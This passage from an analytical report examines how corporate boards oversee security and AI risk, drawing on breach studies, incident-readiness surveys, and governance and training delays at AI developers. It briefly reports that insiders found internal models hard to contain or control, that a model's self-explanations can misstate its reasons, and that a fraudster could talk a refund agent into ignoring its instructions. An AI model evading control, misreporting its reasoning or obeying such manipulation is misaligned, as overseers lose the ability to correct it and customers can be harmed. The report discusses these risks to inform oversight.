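Simple comparisons suggest that board oversight makes security worse. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) examined breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one.

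New committees accounted for most of this. As a committee became more established, its company became less likely to have a breach. One possible reason for the link between new committees and breaches is that companies set up committees after an attack or when they expect one. New committees may also find breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or need several years to improve security. All three could be true, but only the last concerns how well the committee works.

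Other evidence suggests that companies add oversight after breaches. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research on audit committee charters. Companies were more likely to write responsibility for information technology into the charter if they had suffered a breach or already had a technology committee.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, show how much controlling for other differences between companies can change the answer. They identified 307 successful attacks on 224 listed companies between 2005 and 2017. In the raw data, attacked companies were more likely to have a risk committee, largely because banks and other financial companies often have one and also attract attackers. Outside finance, the shares with a risk committee were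 almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.2%.

The researchers then compared companies while allowing for industry, year, size, profitability and other characteristics, most of them measured the year before. With these adjustments, companies with a risk committee were less likely to suffer an attack, the reverse of the earlier result. The false link in the invented example similarly disappeared after adjusting for size.

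This is encouraging evidence for oversight, but it doesn't prove that the committees prevented attacks. The researchers counted any committee with "risk" in its name. Careful managers might also be the reason a company has both a risk committee and good security. Attacks were rare, occurring in 0.47% of company-years, so the result depends on a few hundred cases.

Frank's dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, comes closest to the panel regression described earlier. It covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 confirmed breaches. In an ordinary regression, most of the committees and kinds of director expertise it examined were associated with more breaches. With company fixed effects, companies with a cybersecurity committee had significantly fewer breaches. Frank suggests that the first result arose because companies improved their governance after a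 breach.

That explanation also casts some doubt on the second result. Suppose a company has one breach, in 2010, and sets up a committee in 2011. Its breach rate for the seven years up to 2010 is one in seven. The average in Frank's data is about one in 65, so the company will probably have fewer breaches after 2010 even if the committee does nothing. Comparing the company's breach rates before and after it set up the committee would then make the committee look effective, when the drop was mostly a return to the average rate.

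A researcher could reduce this problem by leaving out the breach that led to each committee, or by comparing each company with others that had a breach in the same year but did not set up a committee.

### When a company learns that a risk is larger

Kamiya and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how a belief could change spending. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company C, and the company can lower the probability of such an attack to p by spending A/p on risk management, where A is fixed. Halving the probability then requires doubling the spending. The total expected cost, p × C + A/p, is lowest when p = √(A/C).

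With A at $10,000, a company that expects an attack to cost $1 million should spend $100,000 and accept a 10% chance of one. If it comes to believe that an attack would cost $4 million, it should spend $200,000 and bring the chance down to 5%. The company spends more because it expects a larger loss, even though the danger itself may not have changed.

In this theory, an attack that teaches a company nothing new shouldn't change its spending on prevention, as long as the company can still afford that spending. But in the published version of *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that companies strengthened their risk management and information technology after an attack and gave managers less incentive to take risks. In the earlier version, they also found that companies became more likely to increase the board's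 oversight of risk.

The researchers conclude that companies learned from attacks that the risk was greater than they had thought. This is fairly good evidence that beliefs affect safeguards, although regulators, customers and lawyers may have demanded some of the same changes. It also suggests that boards often learn about the risk from damage to their own company.

When attackers stole personal financial information, shareholders lost less at companies whose boards had paid more attention to risk management before the attack. But the smaller fall in share price reflects what investors thought, and attackers could have stolen just as much customer data from these companies.

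The theory also shows why a board's concern might not protect the public. C includes only the costs to the company, so a board could follow the formula exactly and still do nothing about an agent that harms only customers.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Boards will probably react to AI failures much as they reacted to security breaches, by adding committees and controls afterwards. If so, an early study may well find that companies with more AI oversight have had more AI incidents. That would be a poor reason to abolish the oversight, since the incidents would have prompted it.

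It is less certain that committees that reduce breaches would also reduce AI failures. A cybersecurity committee has established standards to follow, and everyone in the company wants to keep thieves out. The bank chose to use the refund agent, however, and an executive may lose money if the committee restricts it. The research on technology committees also suggests that any benefit could take years to appear, and a company may replace its AI agents several times by then.

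Cybersecurity researchers can also draw on mandatory disclosures. Kamiya and colleagues chose to study breaches of personal data because laws in most US states required companies to tell the people affected. Companies rarely have to disclose AI errors in this way, and they seldom mention them in annual reports. A comparison of reported AI incidents could therefore make some companies look more dangerous just because they report more honestly.

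In the 2021 study, a successful attack also lowered the share prices of other companies in the same industry, which suggests that investors thought those companies were at risk too. Directors might respond similarly to an AI failure at a competitor, so studying their responses could avoid some of these problems.

If another bank lost millions through its refund agent, researchers could ask directors at other banks how worried they were before and after the news, then check a year later which banks had tested their own agents. The news would be a source of worry from outside the company, but managers would read it too and might order the tests before any director asked.

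## How companies respond to AI incidents and whether they delay deployment

The invented bank has time to prepare when another bank's refund agent fails, but when its own agent fails, it has to notice the problem, trace the cause, stop the agent and tell the right people. Companies have practised these steps for cyberattacks, though an AI failure can make each of them harder.

### What an AI incident requires

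Security tools that look for intruders won't detect an AI refund agent's rejection of a valid claim. The customer gets a polite message with a plausible reason, just as they would if the rejection were correct. Someone has to decide the claim again to find the mistake.

Checking a sample of decisions helps, but a small sample can easily miss a change in the error rate. Suppose the agent normally rejects 1% of valid claims, and a software update raises that to 2%. If the bank receives 10,000 valid claims a week, the agent will wrongly deny refunds to about 100 more customers every week. An employee who rechecks 100 of those claims each week would find, on average, one mistake before the update and two after it. But in about 40% of the weeks after the update, the employee would find one mistake or none, and would have no reason to report a problem.

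Many companies don't check everything their AI does. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those and similar jobs. 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people step in only when something alerts them, and 20% didn't know. Waiting for an alert works better for break-ins than for AI mistakes that look plausible, because those may not trigger one.

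Once the bank notices the errors, it needs to trace what the agent did. A useful log records what the agent read, which instructions and model version it used, and every action it took in the bank's systems. Without the version, staff may not realise that a supplier's update caused the errors. The agent's own explanation isn't enough, because a language model can give a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision. In the same poll, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence.

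Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent before anyone knows the cause. Executives may resist this more than disconnecting a hacked computer, because most of the agent's refund decisions are probably right and complaints will pile up if it stops. The head of customer service, for instance, may want to wait for proof. The bank could give the decision to whoever is on duty in the risk department, and keep enough trained staff to handle urgent complaints by hand. ISACA's *The AI security gap* recommends tested procedures for shutting down or overriding AI processes that could have a big impact. A test might show that closing the chat window on the bank's website doesn't stop queued refunds.

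Finally, the bank needs a rule for when to tell the board. A good rule would add up related errors, whether the bank or its customers lost the money. A rule based on the size of each loss would be useless because the agent can't pay out more than $50 at a time. If the agent wrongly rejected 4,000 claims of $30 each, customers would lose $120,000 without any single case looking important. The rule might require managers to tell the risk committee within a day about any problem that affects more than 1,000 customers or may have broken the law.

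### Plans, shutdowns and rehearsals

The clearest figures on readiness come from the people who would handle these incidents. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports further results from ISACA's poll. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a separate ISACA survey of more than 1,800 security professionals. *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (PwC, 2026) covers 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, though PwC put some questions only to certain groups.

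| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA poll | Don't know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident | 56% |
| ISACA poll | Could halt it within an hour | 32% |
| ISACA poll | Don't know whether there is a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI | 39% |
| ISACA poll | Have a documented process and test it regularly | 12% |
| ISACA security survey | Have never rehearsed an AI incident | 64% |
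| ISACA security survey | Rehearse AI incidents regularly | 8% |
| ISACA security survey | Have no playbook for AI incidents, or don't know of one | 48% |
| PwC | Have fully formalised plans for keeping operations running through cyber incidents | 39% |

The 56% probably overstates how many companies would struggle to stop an AI system, because a privacy lawyer who doesn't know how may have a colleague who does. But the respondents who expect a quick halt may be too confident. While 32% think they could stop a system within an hour, only 12% test their process regularly, so at least 20% either rely on a process that isn't regularly tested or don't have one.

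European companies don't seem better prepared. Among 681 European respondents to the ISACA poll, 59% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system and 21% said they could do it within half an hour, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*. In *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, Mascellino (2026) puts the share that has never rehearsed an AI incident at 71%, while Hinton puts it at 64% for the same security survey. The 71% figure probably covers only European respondents, since Hinton says that Europe runs fewer exercises.

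Even companies that rehearse their response to AI incidents may be practising for the wrong failure. The scenarios Mascellino lists are data exposed through AI systems, phishing and fraud that use AI, and employees misusing AI tools. A bank could rehearse all of these without practising how to respond to an AI agent that rejects valid claims.

PwC's figure covers cyber incidents in general, so it is limited evidence about plans for AI incidents, but it does show that many companies haven't finished planning even for the more familiar cyber incidents. Markovic (2026) reports in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* that nearly a quarter of the leaders asked weren't developing formal plans at all. Half of the security leaders surveyed named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, more than named any other threat.

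Companies also differ on who is in charge of AI. When PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for governing AI and managing its risks, 29% named the technology function, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the security function. Any of these could work, but 20% of respondents in ISACA's poll didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, so they may not know whom to contact during an incident.

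Like PwC, ISACA has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI courses and credentials. But its respondents have less reason than directors to flatter the board. Only 38% were confident that their board understood AI risks and acted on them.

### When an incident reaches the top

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports what large companies say they did after an AI incident. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM in September 2026. According to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026), the executives worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

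Of these executives, 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Among those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, or about 32% of the whole sample.

IBM counts agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions driven by AI and AI security breaches as incidents, so a stolen customer database and a badly handled complaint could both qualify. The 80% figure also combines incidents that reached the board with those that reached only a top executive. The respondents were senior executives themselves, so an incident they knew about had often already reached senior management. The figure is therefore weak evidence that boards hear about AI failures.

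An earlier IBM survey (2026) covered 2,000 executives responsible for technology between January and April. Their organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents a year that required human intervention or correction, according to extracts on longform.social. Of these, 17% were severe, or about nine per organisation, though a few companies with hundreds of incidents could have raised the average. The executives expected to have 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than they had at the time, which implies about 1,200 agents and one incident a year for every 22 of them. It would be surprising if none of these incidents had been reported to company leaders.

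The 40% is even harder to interpret. As Nordqvist points out, a company can respond by changing its software or training its staff without revising its policy. If the $50 cap was in the bank's policy but the software didn't enforce it, the right response would be to fix the software. Another bank might rewrite its policy and leave the faulty agent running. A better survey would cover what changed in the system that failed and whether it failed the same way again.

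IBM sells AI and consulting services, so it benefits when executives conclude that their governance has fallen behind. Still, the finding that most organisations did not change their policies is consistent with the research on annual reports, which found that companies rarely changed their warnings noticeably after an incident.

### Why boards may learn little from incidents

In cybersecurity research by Kamiya and colleagues, companies strengthened their defences after attacks from which they apparently learned that the risk was larger than they had thought. Most AI incidents are probably too small to have that effect. Managers at the bank can correct a bad refund and move on. Unless somebody adds up the errors, the board hears about a few unlucky customers instead of one faulty system. Directors can't easily learn from other companies either, because annual reports almost never mention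 harm that AI has already caused.

A board can draw the wrong lesson from a severe incident. In IBM's earlier survey, 37% of severe incidents exposed data or breached security, and 33% caused failures that spread from one system to another. A board that treats a leak purely as a cybersecurity problem may never ask why an AI agent had access to the data.

Boards can also blame the supplier. If a supplier's update caused the refund agent's errors, the directors might demand compensation or switch suppliers. Either response could be justified, but the bank would still have no test to catch the next bad update. IBM's September survey suggests this weakness is common. More than half of the executives (54%) acknowledged gaps or limits in how their governance covers AI used by vendors and partners, only 21% continuously monitored third-party AI risk, and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

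Executives disagree about who should be liable for harm caused by AI. When IBM asked about legal liability for significant harm caused by an AI system, 20% said the company using it and the vendor should share liability proportionally, 14% said the vendor should be liable, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that doesn't yet adequately exist. Asked what they would need to manage more autonomous agents by 2027, 33% chose legal or contractual terms for vendors' liability, slightly more than the 29% who chose the ability to halt agents immediately across the company. A company needs both, because a contract only helps it recover money after an agent has failed.

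Competition gives managers a reason to play down AI incidents. People Matters reports that in IBM's survey of technology executives, 80% were working under AI transformation mandates driven by their chief executive, while 11% thought their organisation was fully prepared for the number of agents it expected to deploy in the next year. An executive in that position can easily describe an incident as a minor early problem. The board may accept this, especially if it already worries about falling behind competitors.

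Regulators may have more influence than incidents do. Among executives in the EU, 41% told IBM they were speeding up investment in governance ahead of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which begin in December 2027. In the UK, the most common reason for such investment was the expectations of sector regulators, cited by 27%. If these companies end up with good safeguards, their boards' views of AI risk may have had little to do with it.

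### Continuing within limits

IBM also asked what organisations do when they want to deploy AI before their governance is ready. Of the respondents, 56% said they continue within agreed risk limits while governance adapts, and 33% said they delay deployment until governance is ready. These answers describe a general approach, and the survey didn't check them against particular projects.

IBM presents the 56% as companies pressing ahead, but limiting how a company uses an AI system is also a form of restraint, and it can protect customers better than a delay. For example, a bank that first offers a refund agent to 500 customers and has an employee review every rejection can find out how the agent fails while little is at stake. If the bank instead waits for its governance to be ready, it might only be waiting for a committee to approve a policy, and then launch the agent for every customer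 at once.

This defence works only if the limits stop the agent from doing something it would otherwise have done. The $50 cap applies to each refund but not to the total, so fraudsters could still take $2 million with 40,000 refunds, which automated software might manage in a weekend. A second limit of $100,000 a day would stop them after 2,000 refunds on the first day. But if the bank raises that limit every time the agent reaches it, it won't restrict losses. Neither limit helps customers whose valid claims the agent rejects, but the bank could protect them by requiring an employee to confirm rejections.

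A limit also has to hold when the agent malfunctions. PwC advises that when an outcome must be correct every time, an agent's output should first pass through "a control the agent cannot influence". A $50 limit meets that standard if it is enforced by a check in the payment system that the agent can't alter. Putting the limit in the agent's instructions isn't enough, because a fraudster might get the agent to ignore them.

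IBM's figures suggest that some companies' limits are loose. Only 37% of executives said their board had reviewed a formal estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance. At least 19% of the sample, or about a third of those who continue, must therefore be working within "agreed" limits without such an estimate. They could still have strict technical limits, since a bank can cap refunds without estimating the cost of its governance gaps. But their boards would have less basis for judging whether the limits are tight enough.

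Executives seem willing to restrict AI agents in at least one area, cyber defence. Only 22% of those PwC surveyed would let agents carry it out entirely without human approval. Another 38% would allow partial autonomy, and 36% preferred people to lead, with AI in support. More than half (55%) ranked the reliability and maturity of the technology among their top three barriers to giving agents more autonomy, which suggests that risk was part of the reason. However, executives were saying what they would authorise, not reporting what their companies had done. Security teams may also be more careful than a customer service department with a savings target, because they know how badly an automated defence can go wrong.

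### Companies that pulled back

Companies rarely announce that they have held back an AI system. The documented cases mostly involve systems that had already attracted complaints in public.

Apple suspended its AI news summaries in January 2025 because some of them were wrong. Apple builds its own models but was not among the leading AI developers. A summary of BBC alerts on iPhones had falsely suggested that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. After the BBC complained in December 2024, Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for all news and entertainment apps. The pressure came from publishers, and the obvious reason was the risk of spreading false news under their names.

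Commonwealth Bank of Australia's decision in August 2025 to reverse planned job cuts had more to do with cost. The bank had planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union said calls were increasing and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then apologised, admitted that it had assessed the jobs wrongly and reversed the cuts. The union's challenge had forced it to correct its overestimate of how much work the bot could replace.

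The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Taco Bell, the American restaurant chain, was rethinking where to use AI ordering after customers complained. The chain had put the system in more than 500 drive-throughs, where some customers found it frustrating and others played tricks on it. One viral video showed an order for 18,000 cups of water. The company's technology chief said employees might do better at busy restaurants. This would narrow the deployment, but mainly because the system gave poor service, since wrong orders posed little danger.

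In February 2026, Ring, Amazon's home camera business, cancelled a planned integration with Flock Safety, whose AI-equipped cameras help police track vehicles. The integration would have let police forces that use Flock request footage from Ring's customers. The companies said the integration would take more time and resources than they had expected. But they announced the decision days after a Super Bowl advertisement for a different Ring feature, which uses AI to search for lost dogs, had raised widespread fears of surveillance. They may have cancelled for the reason they gave, or because of those fears.

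No regulator publicly ordered any of these changes, and there is no public evidence that a board did. Directors may have asked questions in private, especially at Commonwealth Bank, where the dispute made national news. The cases are also a poor guide to how often boards restrain AI, because the public rarely hears about it when they succeed. If the invented bank's risk committee delayed the refund agent after it failed a fraud test, customers would have no bad experience to complain about, and the bank would have little reason to disclose the delay.

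## Whether the boards of AI developers restrain them

Directors of ordinary companies rarely mention losing control of an AI system, but the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems discuss it openly. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI and called on developers to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

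If believing in severe risks is enough to make a company hold back, these companies should be holding back. Their leaders' statements aren't perfect evidence of belief, because warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. Still, there is much less doubt about what these executives believe than about what most directors do. It is harder to tell whether their boards agree, and whether the boards' views make any difference.

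### Who can stop a model

A developer can decide not to train a model, not to let its staff use it, or not to release it to customers. Different people may control these decisions, and the power to choose directors is separate from all three.

US companies usually file a Form S-1 with the SEC before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

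A Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so if they agree, they can outvote all the other shareholders.

The Trust can replace directors who refuse to hold back a dangerous model, but its shares carry no vote on whether to train or release one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and describes the Trust as more a governance body than an AI safety body. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, but Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise.

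Anthropic's main safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy and informed the board and the Trust. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself.

Some directors at OpenAI have more direct power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the company that builds the models. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Under terms OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general, this committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standard. The terms are less explicit about training a model or using it internally.

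When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The others could have had to review a launch that they had already supported as company directors. OpenAI agreed to have at least two foundation directors outside the company's board within a year.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have conventional boards, and their published safety frameworks mostly leave decisions about particular models to managers. The table shows the structures of all five companies and the safety rules they had published by late 2025.

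| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could hold back a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses a majority, and the founders control the vote for the rest | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Managers, or the foundation's safety committee for a release |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with two founders holding a majority of the votes | Internal safety councils |
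| Microsoft | Shareholders, none of whom has control | Senior executives |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding a majority of the votes | Senior executives |

At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also controls the vote that elects the board. Directors can question him, but they can't expect to prevail if they disagree with him about a model. Microsoft's directors are formally in a stronger position because no single shareholder can remove them. The board of either company could try to replace a chief executive it disagreed with about a model.

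### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to restrain the company once. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

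There is only weak evidence that the episode was a safety dispute, as it is often described. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it and concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the previous directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. However, OpenAI's new board commissioned that review, and one former director later gave examples of Altman withholding information, including about safety.

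The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman is evidence that a board's legal power has limits. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run an AI company without its researchers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem if it installed directors who wanted to stop a model that most employees wanted to build. A chief executive who ignored a serious danger might lose the staff too.

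### What developers tell investors

Anthropic's S-1 is far more explicit about severe risks than the filings of most listed companies. It includes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That is about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

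The listed companies' 10-Ks are milder. Microsoft warned in its 10-K for the year to June 2025 that poor AI practices at Microsoft or elsewhere could harm individuals, customers or society. In their 10-Ks for 2024, Alphabet warned that unintended uses of its AI could affect human rights, privacy and employment, and Meta listed problems such as misinformation, bias and discrimination. The next table compares Anthropic's S-1 with what Saeri and colleagues found in the public documents of 13 large listed developers in early 2026.

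| Subject | Anthropic's S-1 | Listed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention | 15% acknowledged misalignment |
| Misuse | People could use AI models to build deadly weapons | Alphabet and Microsoft warned that their models could help with cyberattacks |
| Pace and competition | Models could improve too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place | None acknowledged a race that leads developers to release unsafe AI |

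Anthropic still writes about pace as a risk to its business, as is usual in a risk factor. It warns that inadequate safety measures could lead to incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. In the September essay, Amodei focused mainly on the danger to the public and wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make it worse. Mowshowitz points out that the S-1 describes automating AI research as central to Anthropic's plans, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't do this. An investor could therefore read the filing as a warning against going either too fast or too slowly.

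Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company. The filing does mention the end of humanity, but a company can play down an extreme risk by naming it briefly and spending most of 93 pages on ordinary ones.

The law partly explains why the document is so long. A company that sells shares using a misleading registration statement can be liable to investors even if it didn't intend to mislead them. Its directors can also be personally liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's directors therefore had a stronger reason to read these warnings than directors usually have with a 10-K, but we can't tell from the text which of them believed the warnings.

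### A warning that changed in eight days

Companies rarely revise their AI warnings noticeably, even after an incident, but Anthropic changed one twice in quick succession. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold had been met.

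Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a safety report published the day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

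METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its own estimate on 5 November, between the two filings. It said that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

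If Anthropic's directors relied on the August report, they may have thought they had more time than they did. But they may have seen the internal data and known more than the public. Either way, Anthropic gave access to an outside evaluator that was free to disagree with it publicly, which is stronger oversight than most boards have arranged for AI.

The new wording shows that somebody at Anthropic was tracking a specific measure of danger and telling the people who drafted the filing. But "we" in a prospectus means the company, so it is unclear from the sentence whether the directors made the determination, approved it or only heard about it.

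### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also described a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve.

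The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Dozens more had already moved, and the delay could last past January if the work isn't finished (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

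This is an unusually clear case of deployment restraint. The companies in the previous section mostly pulled back after complaints, and their motives were mixed. Anthropic acted without a public failure and gave risk as its reason. Postponing a large training run might also have helped its finances, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, largely because it had rented $5 billion of expensive computing capacity at short notice. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, and saving money on computing wouldn't explain why the company moved so many of its researchers to safety work.

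Whether six weeks is a long time depends on the purpose of the delay. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could halve it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Pretraining is only part of AI research, so while the new run waits, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, and use what they learn when the run begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even six days would be only a seventh of the six weeks.

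These assessments are compatible, because Anthropic could give up a large part of its lead and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also doesn't measure gains in security and alignment, which Amodei says the company wants. If the extra staff make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives no later. Outsiders won't know whether it was worthwhile until they see what those employees achieve.

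Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Such delays can add up because each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) put both versions into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

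| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
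| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

These estimates come from the same model, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also assume that Anthropic would keep waiting throughout a period of very rapid progress, which it hasn't promised to do. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

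In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if six more generations of Claude separated today's models from extremely dangerous ones, the waits would total 84 days. But Lifland sees even a short wait as useful practice, because a company that has tried one could lengthen it more easily than a company that never has.

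### What the board and the Trust did

The public accounts of the delay credit Amodei and the company. Neither Lotz's report for Axios nor Nolan's for Fortune mentions the board or the Trust. The record does not show whether the directors proposed the delay, demanded it, approved it or learned of it after executives had decided.

That silence is especially unhelpful at Anthropic because its leaders hold several roles. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, a director and one of the founders who control the 50.1% share, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. If the chief executive is worried about AI risk, at least one director is too. It would be more revealing to know what the directors chosen by the Trust would have done if the executives had wanted to go ahead in November.

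Investors gave the board little reason to object to the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Shareholders may have approved of the caution, or thought that the next model must be impressive if it needed such care. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the delay clearly didn't cause the kind of fall in the share price that would test a board's willingness to accept it.

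Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would make it easier for directors to defend an expensive delay in court, but it also leaves them wide discretion to decide that releasing a model benefits humanity.

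### Models that stay inside the company

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens or thousands, and anonymous sources aren't a representative sample. But unlike most outside critics, these employees have seen the models.

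OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company dismissed the concerns as groundless.

Anthropic's reply shows why releases alone are an incomplete measure of restraint. A model that customers can't use may still write the company's code, run experiments and help to train its successor. It can be stolen, and if it is misaligned, it can do harm through this work. Even if OpenAI's safety committee blocked every release, much of this risk would remain unless the committee also used its broader power to demand safeguards. To restrain internal use, boards need to know what the internal models are doing, and few people outside the research teams can tell them.

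A director who wanted an independent view of the risks could start by asking some of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Lawyers and compliance staff at an ordinary company seldom publish their doubts about its products, but 1,386 employees of AI developers signed this public statement in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development.

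### Is belief enough?

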